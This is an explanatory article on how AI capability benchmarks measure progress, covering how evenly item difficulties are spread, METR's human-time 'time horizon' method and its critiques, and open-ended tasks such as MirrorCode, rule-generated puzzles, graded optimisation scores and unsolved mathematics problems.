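Using these ratings, Zhou and colleagues found that many benchmarks either don't require a given skill or require it at around levels 3 and 4, where current models differed most. Some, such as TimeQA, a set of questions about time, had low demands throughout, while MMLU-Pro, a broad set of exam questions, covered a wide range of levels.

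Sun and colleagues put numbers on evenness. They rescale the fitted difficulties of each benchmark so that its easiest item is at 0 and its hardest at 1. For $n$ items in order of difficulty, $z_{(1)} \le \dots \le z_{(n)}$, they compare each one with a point in an evenly spaced row, $u_i = (i-\tfrac{1}{2})/n$. The mismatch distance is the average difference:

$$W_1 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left|z_{(i)}-u_i\right|$$

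Five items at 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 1, for example, would need to move to 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, an average move of 0.22. The second measure, $G$, is the largest gap between neighbouring items, which is 0.7 here.

Three theorems explain why these numbers matter. The first concerns comparisons between two models. Let $\Delta(z)$ be the difference between their success rates at difficulty $z$, and suppose it changes by at most $L$ per unit of difficulty. Let $D_B$ be the difference between their scores on the benchmark, and $D_\mu$ the difference they would have on a test with some target distribution $\mu$. With $W_1$ as the distance between the benchmark's distribution and the target,

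$$|D_B - D_\mu| \le L\,W_1$$

MATH-500, a selection from MATH, has a distance of 0.164 from an even spread. If $L$ is 0.5, score differences on MATH-500 can deviate from those on an evenly spread test by at most about 8 points. A model that would lead by more than that on the evenly spread test must therefore also lead on MATH-500. Because $L$ is usually unknown, the theorem is more useful for identifying what causes distortion than for estimating its size in a given case.

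The second theorem gives a reason for choosing an even spread. Suppose one model is better than another by $\rho$ on average over the whole range, but we don't know at which difficulties its advantage lies. The smallest lead that a test with distribution $\mu$ might show is

$$V_\rho(\mu) = \inf_{\Delta}\int \Delta(z)\,d\mu(z)$$

where $\Delta$ can be any pattern of differences that averages $\rho$. The theorem states that $V_\rho(\mu)$ is never more than $\rho$ and reaches it only if $\mu$ is uniform. With any other distribution, the advantage could lie mostly where the test has few items.

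This argument depends on the choice of difficulty scale. Averaging over the range treats equal intervals on the scale as equally important, and if we stretched the upper half, a different set of items would count as evenly spread. Sun and colleagues recommend the uniform distribution only as a default. A company that wants to know how a model will do on its own work should test it on tasks with the same mix of difficulties as that work.

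The third theorem states the earlier point about coverage gaps precisely. Suppose training raises a model's success rate by at least $a$ over a stretch of difficulty of width $w$. We run the model $k$ times on each item, both before and after training, and accept a false-alarm rate of $\alpha$. If $w \le G$, the improvement can fall entirely between two items, and the guaranteed chance of detecting it is only $\alpha$, no matter how large $k$ is. If $w > G$, at least one item must lie inside the stretch, and the guaranteed chance approaches 1 as $k$ grows.

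The worst case is unusual because it requires success rates to jump on tasks inside the gap without changing on easier or harder ones. The logistic model used to estimate the difficulties rules this out, since higher ability raises the chance of success on every item. Under that model, a gap hides progress only if it is wide compared with a single item's S-shaped curve. Training that teaches a narrow skill could still come close to the worst case.

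The table gives the results for six of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Items | Mismatch distance | Largest gap | Five largest gaps together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA (school science) | 4,241 | 0.178 | 0.045 | 0.175 |
| MATH-500 (contest mathematics) | 500 | 0.164 | 0.058 | 0.175 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 164 | 0.148 | 0.165 | 0.423 |
| AIME24 (contest mathematics) | 30 | 0.077 | 0.179 | 0.502 |
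| CORE-Bench Hard (reproducing research) | 45 | 0.036 | 0.113 | 0.363 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 1,000 | 0.080 | 0.027 | 0.127 |

Ten of the 25 benchmarks have a mismatch distance of at least 0.1, and eight have a gap of at least a tenth of the difficulty range. Only HumanEval is in both groups. The benchmarks with a high mismatch distance are mostly large and have many items of similar difficulty, while those with wide gaps are mostly small. ZebraLogic does fairly well on both measures, so a reasonably even spread is possible in practice.

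AIME24's five largest gaps cover half of its difficulty range, mainly because it has only 30 items. If 30 items were scattered at random over the range, the five largest gaps would still cover about 46% of it on average. Sun and colleagues point out that the gaps are real nonetheless, and developers often use this contest to monitor training. HumanEval is a clearer case of poor coverage. Its five largest gaps cover 42% of its range, compared with about 13% if its 164 items were placed at random.

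Because each benchmark has its own scale from 0 to 1, these results don't measure how hard a benchmark is overall. Three of the 25 are versions of the same logic puzzle, with three, five and seven objects to put in order. Their mismatch distances are all between 0.077 and 0.099, although puzzles with more objects are generally harder. A benchmark could be evenly spread and still be so easy that every leading model scores close to 100%. This is more likely because none of the 12 models used for most of the estimates is at the frontier, so the items rated hardest may be easy for the best models.

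### Filling the gaps

Sun and colleagues also built BenchFill, a method for adding items at the midpoint of a gap in a benchmark's range of difficulty. A language model receives four existing items near that difficulty and writes four variations of each. The 12 models then attempt the new items, and BenchFill calculates each item's difficulty from their results and known abilities. The variations closest to the target difficulty become the starting points for the next round, for up to eight rounds. Another model checks the answers, and human experts review the final choice.

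In one case, the original problem is to find how many white rooks fit on an 8×8 chessboard with six black rooks if rooks may attack only the opposite colour. Its difficulty is 0.864. The target was 0.885, and a version with a 9×9 board and seven black rooks had a difficulty of 0.886.

Adding three new items to each of eight benchmarks reduced the combined width of the three largest gaps in difficulty by 33% on average. Perfectly placed items would have reduced it by 35%, and a simpler rewriting method with the same budget reduced it by 18%. Sun and colleagues also released larger versions of four mathematics contests, including a version of AIME24 with 50 problems instead of 30.

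To test whether filling a gap in difficulty helps a benchmark detect progress, they trained three models, one for each of three AIME contests, to improve at the difficulty level of the gap. None of the original contests showed a statistically significant gain, but all three did after one BenchFill item was added to each. The reported gains imply that the new item alone accounts for 23, 27 and 32 additional correct answers out of 32 attempts. In the last case, the model went from never solving the new item to always solving it, while its results on the 30 original problems barely changed. Training may therefore have taught it a particular kind of problem rather than improved it on all problems of that difficulty.

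Removing items from a larger benchmark can make its coverage of difficulty more even. Sun and colleagues removed items from the difficulty levels that had the most in eight mathematics benchmarks, then compared each benchmark's ranking of 12 models with the ranking from the other seven. The average correlation rose from 0.89 to 0.93, while removing items at random left it almost unchanged. More than half of the improvement came from one benchmark, Minerva-Math, and three of the eight didn't improve.

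Neither method extends a benchmark to higher difficulty levels. BenchFill can estimate a new item's difficulty only if some models solve it, so it can fill gaps below the level of the strongest of the 12 models but can't add a graded series of harder items above that level.

### How many items still separate current models?

In *MMGist*, Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) tested 12 recent models from five companies, ranging from small to flagship, on 23,250 items from 18 vision-language benchmarks, which test models on questions about images. The models' average success rate was above 90% on 49.7% of the items, so these items do little to separate them.

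At the other end, every model got the same 695 items, or 3%, wrong. Yuan and colleagues checked these by hand and found that 27.8% were defective. Some had a wrong official answer, some were ambiguous, and on others the grading software rejected correct answers in an unexpected form. A fit based on models' answers would place these defective items at the top of the difficulty scale, together with the truly hard ones.

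Many other items measured the wrong thing. Yuan and colleagues removed 41% of the collection because models often answered those items correctly without seeing the image. They then removed the items that were too easy, which left 8,831. After reviewing suspicious cases, they rejected 1,569 of the 8,831 (18%) as flawed. So defects were far more common among the items that still challenged models than the small number of unsolved items suggests.

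The 7,262 items that remained gave nearly the same ranking of 27 models as the full collection, with a correlation of 0.98, but scores were 20 points lower on average. The difference between the five best and five worst models grew from 27 points to 32. This selection will also become outdated, because it depends on what 12 models could do in 2026. Yuan and colleagues expect some of the remaining items to be easy for future models, and recommend repeating the selection with newer ones.

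## What did METR learn from arranging tasks by human working time?

METR has made the fullest attempt so far to build a scale on which steady progress looks steady. It orders tasks by how long they take humans, so even tasks that no model solves have a place on the scale. It summarizes each model's ability as a time horizon, the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time.

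### From working time to a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Here are five of them.

| Time for a person | Task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick out the shell script from four file names |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
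| 9 minutes | Find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a program that converts data to another format, working out the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Rewrite parts of a tool for testing trading strategies so that it runs 30 times faster |

METR took 97 tasks from HCAST, its collection of software tasks, and seven from RE-Bench, a set of eight-hour research tasks. Hardly any of these take a person less than a minute, so they were too hard to measure models from before 2023. METR therefore wrote 66 more tasks that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, and finished them before it saw any model's answers.

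The method has four steps.

1. METR hires professionals in the relevant field, gives them roughly the same instructions and tools as the AI models, and times them. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. If two people take one hour and four hours, for example, the length is two hours. If METR has no successful timing, a researcher estimates the length.
2. Each model attempts every task several times, usually six to eight, and software marks each attempt as a success or a failure.
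3. METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results. This is the formula from item response theory again, but the difficulty of a task is now the logarithm of its length, and a model's ability is the logarithm of its time horizon. For a task of length $t$ and a model with time horizon $h$, it becomes

$$P(\text{solve}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

4. METR reads off the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, which is $h$. The slope $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

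Suppose a model succeeds in 80% of its attempts at 15-minute tasks, 50% at one-hour tasks, 20% at four-hour tasks and 6% at 16-hour tasks. A curve with $\beta = 1$ and $h = 1$ hour fits all four results, so the model's time horizon is one hour. The table compares this model with two stronger ones whose curves have the same slope.

| Time horizon | 15-minute tasks | 1-hour tasks | 4-hour tasks | 16-hour tasks | Average score |
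|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 80% | 50% | 20% | 6% | 39% |
| 2 hours | 89% | 67% | 33% | 11% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 94% | 80% | 50% | 20% | 61% |

Each doubling of the time horizon adds 11 points to the average score. The gain is constant because each of the four task lengths is four times the one before.

### Exponential growth or a few points a year?

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues reported that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the leading model at the time, had a time horizon of about 50 minutes. They calculated that if the trend continued, models would reach a time horizon of one month of human work (167 hours) between late 2028 and early 2031.

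Some critics suspected that the method itself produces the exponential trend. *How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025) showed that models' total scores are enough to reproduce the trend, even without data on which tasks they solved. A METR employee replied in the comments that other curves also give exponential growth. The employee said the trend arises because METR's task lengths are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale and models' raw scores have risen at a roughly steady rate.

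The same improvement can therefore look large when reported as a time horizon and small when reported as a score. METR's tasks take people between one second and about 30 hours, a range of about 17 doublings. If the tasks were spread evenly across those doublings, each doubling of the time horizon would add about 6 percentage points to the score. Another commenter noted that OpenAI's o3 scored about 66%, GPT-5 70% and Claude Opus 4.5 75%. From o3 to Opus 4.5, the score rose by 9 points while the time horizon tripled. Both descriptions are accurate, but a tripling of working time is easier to interpret than 9 points on a particular set of tasks.

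### How much did the trend change when METR added tasks?

In January 2026, METR enlarged the collection to 228 tasks in *Time Horizon 1.1*. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and corrected 53, mostly because the old versions were confusing, had scoring errors or were easy to cheat on. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR had timed people on only 5 of those 31, because paying professionals for days of work is expensive, and it estimated the lengths of the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of the 228 tasks have no usable timing.

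The new tasks changed the estimates for older and newer models in opposite directions.

| Model | Old estimate | New estimate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

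As a result, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, which means time horizons would grow 6.9-fold in a year rather than 4.6-fold. The estimate since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but this comparison reuses the old estimates for the three earliest models.

METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a "slightly different distribution of difficulty", and calls this a natural result of adding tasks without rigid selection rules. METR also changed the software that runs the tests, which it says explains only a small part of the change, and the old and new trends don't include exactly the same models. The two confidence intervals for the doubling time, 129 to 211 days and 107 to 161 days, overlap. Even so, the revision shows that a careful group can change the measured speed of AI progress by about a fifth while trying only to improve its tasks. We can't say which rate is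 right until we decide which population of tasks the collection should represent.

### Running out of long tasks

shash42 also objected that METR had too few tasks where they mattered most. During 2025 the leading time horizons were between one and four hours, and only 14 tasks had lengths in that range. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded about 60% of the time on tasks of one to two hours and never on those of two to four hours. There were only six tasks in the longer group, mostly cybersecurity contests, so its failures could reflect a weakness in one subject. The topics were also public, and AI companies were already training models for cybersecurity and machine learning work. One of the original paper's authors agreed in the comments that the small number of tasks and their distribution were among the method's main limitations.

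The problem worsened as models improved. In February 2026, AIgazine reported METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, a time horizon of 14.5 hours with a 95% confidence interval from 6 to nearly 98 hours. METR then corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, and the estimate fell to about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, METR researcher Cotra (2026) does not take the 12-hour figure literally, because the benchmark was nearly saturated.

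To locate the 50% point precisely, METR needs plenty of tasks on both sides of it. It had few tasks longer than 12 hours and none longer than 30, so the shape of the curve at shorter lengths largely determined where it crossed 50%. In a research note for METR, Alexander Barry (2026) shows that turning all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes into successes would lower its estimated time horizon from 12 hours to 9. This is because the logistic curve can fit occasional failures on trivial tasks only by sloping more gently, which moves the 50% point to longer tasks.

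Barry tested several other choices that METR could reasonably have made:

- Other curve shapes gave estimates for Opus 4.6 that differed by a factor of about 1.5.
- Leaving out the tasks that METR had made public reduced its time horizon by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. A few research tasks from RE-Bench caused nearly all of the difference. Anthropic said it had not trained the model on any of the public tasks.
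- Correcting for errors in the task lengths might reduce it by 25% to 40%, but this figure is very uncertain. Researchers' estimates are often wrong by a factor of two or three, and the tasks with the longest estimates are likely to include many that they overestimated.

For most other models, the choice of curve or of public tasks made less difference, because their 50% points lay further from the end of the scale. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) acknowledged that even the enlarged collection was nearly saturated. By May 2026, the scale that METR had extended four months earlier no longer covered the most capable models. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its graph that month, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

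Errors in timing affect the growth rate less than they affect individual time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated both. METR estimates task length only from people's successful attempts, and in its first study only 286 of 558 timed attempts at HCAST tasks succeeded. But a failed attempt that lasted six hours is still evidence that the task is long. Including the failed attempts raised time horizons by 28% to 47%, but no variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by more than 10%. If every task took twice as long as METR estimates, every time horizon would double and the doubling time would stay the same. A percentage error that grew with task length would be more serious, because it would change the doubling time. METR may have introduced such an error by assigning stronger people to the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler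 couldn't test this without more data.

METR returned to the problem in November 2026 with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, METR added open-ended tasks and tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the originals. It found that some abilities were still improving exponentially. The new tasks extend the scale, but if few people have completed the longest ones, their lengths will be as uncertain as those in the January revision.

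METR also looks for evidence of progress outside its task collection. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined internal information from Anthropic to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Newsroom America reports that AI might be doubling the pace of that research. This approach doesn't require ever longer tasks, but outsiders can't easily check the result because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative.

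### Are tasks of equal length equally hard for AI?

A model with a two-hour time horizon may succeed consistently on some two-hour tasks and fail consistently on others, rather than having a 50% chance on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports this pattern for GPT-5, which had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on the original tasks. Among tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

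If GPT-5 had a 50% chance of success on each attempt at these tasks, all six attempts at a task would have the same result only 3% of the time. Most of the uncertainty is therefore about which tasks GPT-5 can do. Someone who gives it a two-hour job can't rely on trying again after a failure, because the job may be one it never completes. A second attempt does have a real chance of succeeding on the tasks with mixed results.

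Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models and all 228 tasks. When a model tried a task repeatedly, all its attempts had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% that METR's type of curve predicts if attempts are independent. Repeated attempts at a task therefore add less information than independent attempts would, and METR can't make up for a shortage of tasks by running each one more often.

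These results also help explain why METR's curves slope gently. Tasks that take humans two hours vary widely in difficulty for AI, so average success falls only gradually as human time increases, even if each task has a steep curve.

Human time is nevertheless a good overall guide to difficulty on METR's software tasks. METR's formula assumes that every doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian let that amount vary and estimated each task's difficulty from models' results. They found that difficulty rises fairly steadily with human time, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rises. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore requires much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

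The flat stretch mainly affects estimates for models of the GPT-4 era, whose time horizons were between 2 and 15 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the models' abilities without converting them to minutes, and rescaled them to match METR's graph. The two sets of points were almost identical. METR's graph may therefore show models' ability on these tasks more accurately than it shows the exact task lengths they can handle. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth.

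They warn that the relationship between human working time and difficulty for AI may not hold beyond 30 hours. If tasks of two days and two weeks turned out to be about equally hard for AI, a small improvement would raise the time horizon from days to weeks. The graph would then show a leap, because tasks evenly spaced in human time would again be bunched together in difficulty for AI.

Nguyen and Fithian also cite two studies that found only weak links between human time and AI success, one on understanding videos and the other on a broad range of economically relevant tasks. METR excludes some tasks that take a long time only because they are repetitive. Solving 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems would take someone 1,000 hours, but METR would count it as a one-hour task done 1,000 times.

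### Clean tasks and real work

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. They have clear instructions and a result that software can mark, and people can do them without knowing a project's history. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelance contractor could do in two hours. An experienced employee would often be much faster. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some of METR's own programming jobs, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. A job that takes a maintainer ten minutes could therefore count as anything from 50 minutes to three hours of work. AI performance on these jobs agreed with the time horizons only when METR used the contractors' times.

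Kwa and colleagues also rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether conditions change during the task or the worker has limited resources. Models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on both. If this holds outside the test, the time horizon on real work is shorter than on the test tasks but grows about as fast.

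Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, disputes this with data from inside OpenAI and Google. On the companies' own work, models reached an 80% success rate only on much shorter tasks than METR's graph implied. Time horizons extrapolated from the graph were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolation predicted, so the ratio between them increased.

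Part of this difference may come from the comparison. Naam's long time horizons come from converting scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, not from giving the models METR's tasks. Real work may also include impossible requests, whereas Kwa and colleagues confirmed that a person could complete every task in the original collection. If more than a fifth of requests at every length were impossible, no model could reach 80% success at any length. Still, the difference is too large to assume that METR's trend applies unchanged to everyday work.

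The November update provides more direct evidence about work that software can't easily mark. METR had models design new tests of AI, and Newsroom America reports that METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful. A result of zero doesn't show how far the models are from producing a useful design. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed the new tasks, was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended work.

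## Can tasks be made harder without limit?

METR ran short of long tasks because someone has to write each one and pay people to attempt it. A benchmark could last longer if its makers were able to raise the difficulty by changing one setting, such as the size of a program or a puzzle. In an Epoch AI podcast, the engineer Tom Adamczewski describes looking for tasks like this, where the setup stays the same and the difficulty can increase a long way, ideally to infinity.

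### Rebuilding larger and larger programs

Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, which Adamczewski and others developed with METR, applies this idea to software. An AI model gets a program's documentation, some example inputs and a copy of the program that it can run but not read. It must write its own version that produces exactly the same output. The 25 target programs range in length from tens of lines to around 100,000. Adamczewski thinks the benchmark could extend to projects like the Linux kernel, which has tens of millions of lines.

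Each program has hundreds or thousands of tests, and a model solves the task only if its version passes all of them. Epoch AI hides about a third of the tests from the model, so that it can't pass by storing the right answers in a table.

Epoch AI and METR announced the benchmark in April 2026 and released it in full that summer. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 solved 56% of the tasks, GPT-5.5 solved 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview solved 32%. Epoch AI estimates that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 466* that 17 of the 25 programs had at least one perfect run. Another four had a run that passed more than 99% of the tests, but no run on the remaining four did. The hardest program was ruff, a tool that checks and formats Python code.

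Most attempts had a budget of one billion tokens. Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a 16,000-line toolkit for handling evolutionary trees, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes this would take an engineer without AI 2 to 17 weeks. An attempt at one of the largest programs ran for 19 days and cost $2,600.

A task counts as solved only if the program passes every test. Even the showcase result, gotree, falls short by this rule, since its best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests. Failed attempts typically passed at least 90% of the tests. The strict rule may also explain why accounts of the largest programs differ. Clark quotes the MirrorCode paper as counting Opus 4.7's version of Apple's programming language, pkl, among the successes, while The Decoder reports that no model solved any of the large tasks.

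Adamczewski had expected MirrorCode to be very hard for AI, but models mastered many of the early tasks before the benchmark came out. The podcast's explanation is that the tasks are specified precisely. A model can always check what the program has to do and how many tests it still fails, so it can keep working through many times as much text as fits in its context window. Making the program bigger adds more of the same well-defined work.

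Epoch AI has since dropped the small programs from its public leaderboard. It now tests models on 15 medium and large programs, each in two programming languages, and allows ten billion tokens and seven days per attempt. It still describes the benchmark as not fully solved. Scores on this version aren't directly comparable with the 56% at launch, because the tasks and budgets have changed.

Program size is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. One target, qsv_select, only selects and reorders columns in a table, yet Clark lists it at 87,000 lines of code, compared with 61,000 for all of pkl. Most of those lines presumably do something else. Human working time would be a better guide, but Epoch AI's figures for it are guesses. The programs are also open source, so models have probably seen the originals in training and may rebuild them partly from memory. Epoch AI screened for this and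 found that models rebuilt some programs they showed no sign of remembering and failed on some they did remember. It concludes that memory may contribute to the results but doesn't dominate them.

Cost may set the practical limit. If difficulty grows with the logarithm of program size, as it roughly does with the number of steps in the logistic model, each equal increase in difficulty requires multiplying the program's size, and with it the cost of a run. A ten-million-line program is about 100 times as large as the largest in MirrorCode. At the pace and price of the 19-day run, one attempt would take five years and cost $260,000. Cheaper and faster models will lower these figures, but larger programs will be needed as models get better.

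### Puzzles generated by rule

Puzzles take much less work to enlarge, because a computer can generate both the puzzles and their answers from a rule. ZebraLogic, which covered its range of difficulty fairly evenly in the comparison of 25 benchmarks, consists of such puzzles. Several houses stand in a row, each with a different owner, pet, drink and so on, and the solver has to work out from clues what belongs where. With $N$ houses and $M$ attributes, there are $(N!)^M$ possible arrangements. That gives 216 for three houses with three attributes, and about $1.4 \times 10^{17}$ for six houses with six.

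The size setting changes how many facts the solver must track and how many deductions it must make without a mistake. The rules and the kind of reasoning stay the same, and every puzzle still contains all the information needed to solve it. Two puzzles of the same kind and size can still differ a lot in difficulty, because a single good clue can rule out most of the arrangements.

The effect of size also depends on the tools a model may use. A model that can write and run code can write a general solver for such puzzles, and larger puzzles then require little extra skill. Simple programs also fail on large enough versions of some other problems, such as finding a very short route through hundreds of cities. But a failure at that size may mean only that the computer ran out of time.

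Making a task's size adjustable doesn't guarantee that scores will rise gradually either. Long-context benchmarks fill a model's input with a large amount of text or data, often artificially generated, and test whether the model can keep track of it. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) notes that Claude Mythos scored 80% on one of them, GraphWalks, when no earlier model had reached 40%.

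### Scoring by amount

Another way to keep tasks useful as models improve is to give higher scores to solutions that do better than a bare pass. One task in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work, is to speed up a slow database query. The test times the new query but records only whether it meets a threshold, so a query that barely passes gets the same score as one that runs ten times faster.

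*Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) re-scored published runs from eight benchmarks to measure how much information pass/fail scoring loses. Three mostly record only passes and failures: Terminal-Bench 2.0, SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs in software projects) and OSWorld-Verified (operating a desktop computer). The other five provide a numerical result for each run: ALE-Bench (programming contests), SWE-fficiency and AlgoTune (making code faster), MLE-bench (machine learning competitions) and METR's tasks.

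The clearest result comes from ALE-Bench, whose 40 contest problems require the best solution a program can find, such as a good schedule or route. The official score is the average contest performance. Dong and colleagues sorted the ten best models into tiers, grouping models that were statistically indistinguishable from the tier's leader. The official score produced three tiers. They then marked the same runs pass or fail, with the median human contestant as the pass mark. Five models passed 39 of the 40 problems, and all ten fell into one tier. Nearly half of all runs on the benchmark beat the median human, and this pass mark ignores by how much. Giving partial credit below the human level didn't help separate the models, but giving credit above it restored the three tiers.

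Dong and colleagues raised the pass mark on ALE-Bench to the level of the contest winner. The ten best of the newer models then split into two tiers, but 89% of the models released before 2026 scored zero on every problem. The higher pass mark shifted the range of ability that the benchmark could measure but didn't widen it much.

Their own score measures how far a run gets from a baseline towards a reference, and beyond it. Let $J$ be the amount achieved, such as a speed, $J_{\text{base}}$ the baseline and $J_{\text{ref}}$ the result of a human or expert. $G$ is 1 if the solution is valid and 0 if it isn't. The score is

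$$s = G \cdot \min\left(3,\ \max\left(0,\ \frac{\log(J/J_{\text{base}})}{\log(J_{\text{ref}}/J_{\text{base}})}\right)\right)$$

Suppose the task is to make a program faster, the baseline is its original speed, and an expert doubled that speed. The table shows the score under four rules.

| Speed compared with the original | Pass or fail | Partial credit, capped at the expert | Linear | Clipped log-ratio |
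|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 2 times | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 times | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 8 times | 1 | 1 | 7 | 3 |
| 32 times | 1 | 1 | 31 | 3 |

A score shouldn't depend on the unit of measurement, and the credit for successive improvements should add up. Making a program four times as fast, for example, should earn twice the credit of making it twice as fast, because it means doubling the speed twice. If the score changes continuously, only a logarithm meets both requirements. A few extreme results can dominate a linear score. On ALE-Bench, the top 5% of tasks supplied 79% of the linear score and 11% of the logarithmic one.

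The limit of 3 is a convention that protects against weak references. In one SWE-fficiency task, the expert made the code only 1.001 times as fast. Without the limit, a model that doubled the speed would score about 693 on that task, since $\log 2/\log 1.001 \approx 693$. But the limit is also a new ceiling, and if many runs reach it, Dong and colleagues recommend finding a stronger reference. They keep a dated record of the old baseline and reference so that results from different versions of a benchmark can be put on the same scale.

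The benefit depends on how many runs already beat the reference, as the results for the five benchmarks show.

| Benchmark | Runs that beat the reference | Tiers in the top ten, pass or fail | Tiers in the top ten, clipped score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlgoTune | 71% | 2 | 3 |
| ALE-Bench | 48% | 1 | 3 |
| SWE-fficiency (seven models) | 36% | 4 | 4 |
| MLE-bench | 11% | 4 | 3 |
| METR's tasks | 4% | 3 | not available |

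On MLE-bench, pass-or-fail scoring still worked well, and the new graded score did slightly worse because a few extreme results added noise. Graded scoring is therefore most useful once a benchmark has begun to saturate.

Many tasks have no measurable quantity to record as a score. Dong and colleagues found such a quantity in 18 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and in none of the 30 they sampled from SWE-bench Verified, where a bug is either fixed or not. A finer score also doesn't make up for poor tests. When other researchers strengthened the tests in SWE-bench Verified, the typical leading model lost 18% of its passes, while models next to each other in the ranking were usually less than half a point apart.

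When a task's result can be measured as an amount, that measurement can reveal large differences between models that pass equally often. Dong and colleagues ran four models on 13 Terminal-Bench tasks and printed the measurements that the tests normally discard. Three of the models tied on passes. On a task about speeding up a financial calculation, every run by these three passed, but Claude Opus 5 typically made the code 10.9 times as fast, while the other two typically made it 1.3 times as fast.

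### Do optimisation tasks have a ceiling?

In AlgoTune, models speed up numerical programs that people already use, and the test continues after they beat the existing version. PostTrainBench works similarly, giving an AI agent ten hours on one graphics processor to train a small language model to do well on a given benchmark, according to *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026). The leading result was 51.1% in May 2026, and Epoch AI saw no reason for progress to stop there.

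These tasks have limits, though nobody knows exactly where they are. A program has to do some minimum amount of work, and ten hours of training can improve a small model only so much. As solutions approach the best possible one, scores will level off even if the models are improving as quickly as before.

Some benchmarks use a theoretical best value as the top of the scale. *AI4AI-Bench* (2026) tests AI agents on designing machine learning algorithms. On some tasks that involve predicting text, it awards full marks only when a model predicts every word with certainty. Ordinary text is never that predictable, so the highest achievable score is below full marks by an unknown amount.

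The choice of reference also affects the ranking. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), another test of speeding up programs, compared several ways of turning speedups into scores. When scores measured progress towards the best speedup any agent had found, the top two agents and the last kept their places, but the order of the agents in between changed.

### Problems that nobody has solved

GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, which left little room for harder mathematics problems with known answers. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath: Open Problems* instead collects problems that mathematicians have tried and failed to solve, so human ability doesn't limit how hard the test can be. One problem is to find an algorithm that decides whether a knot would come undone if the string could pass through itself once. For each problem, someone writes a program that can check a proposed solution,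 even though nobody has found one yet.

However, the problems have no agreed order of difficulty. The mathematicians who contribute them rate how notable a solution would be, and Epoch AI aims for an even spread across these ratings. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* defines a "major advance" as a result that the typical mathematician in a broad area such as number theory would take note of, and a "breakthrough" as one that the typical mathematician in any area would want to know about. These ratings measure importance rather than difficulty, and there is little agreement even about importance. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who helped choose the problems, wrote for Epoch AI that tastes "differ widely" and that every mathematician will wonder why some of the problems were included.

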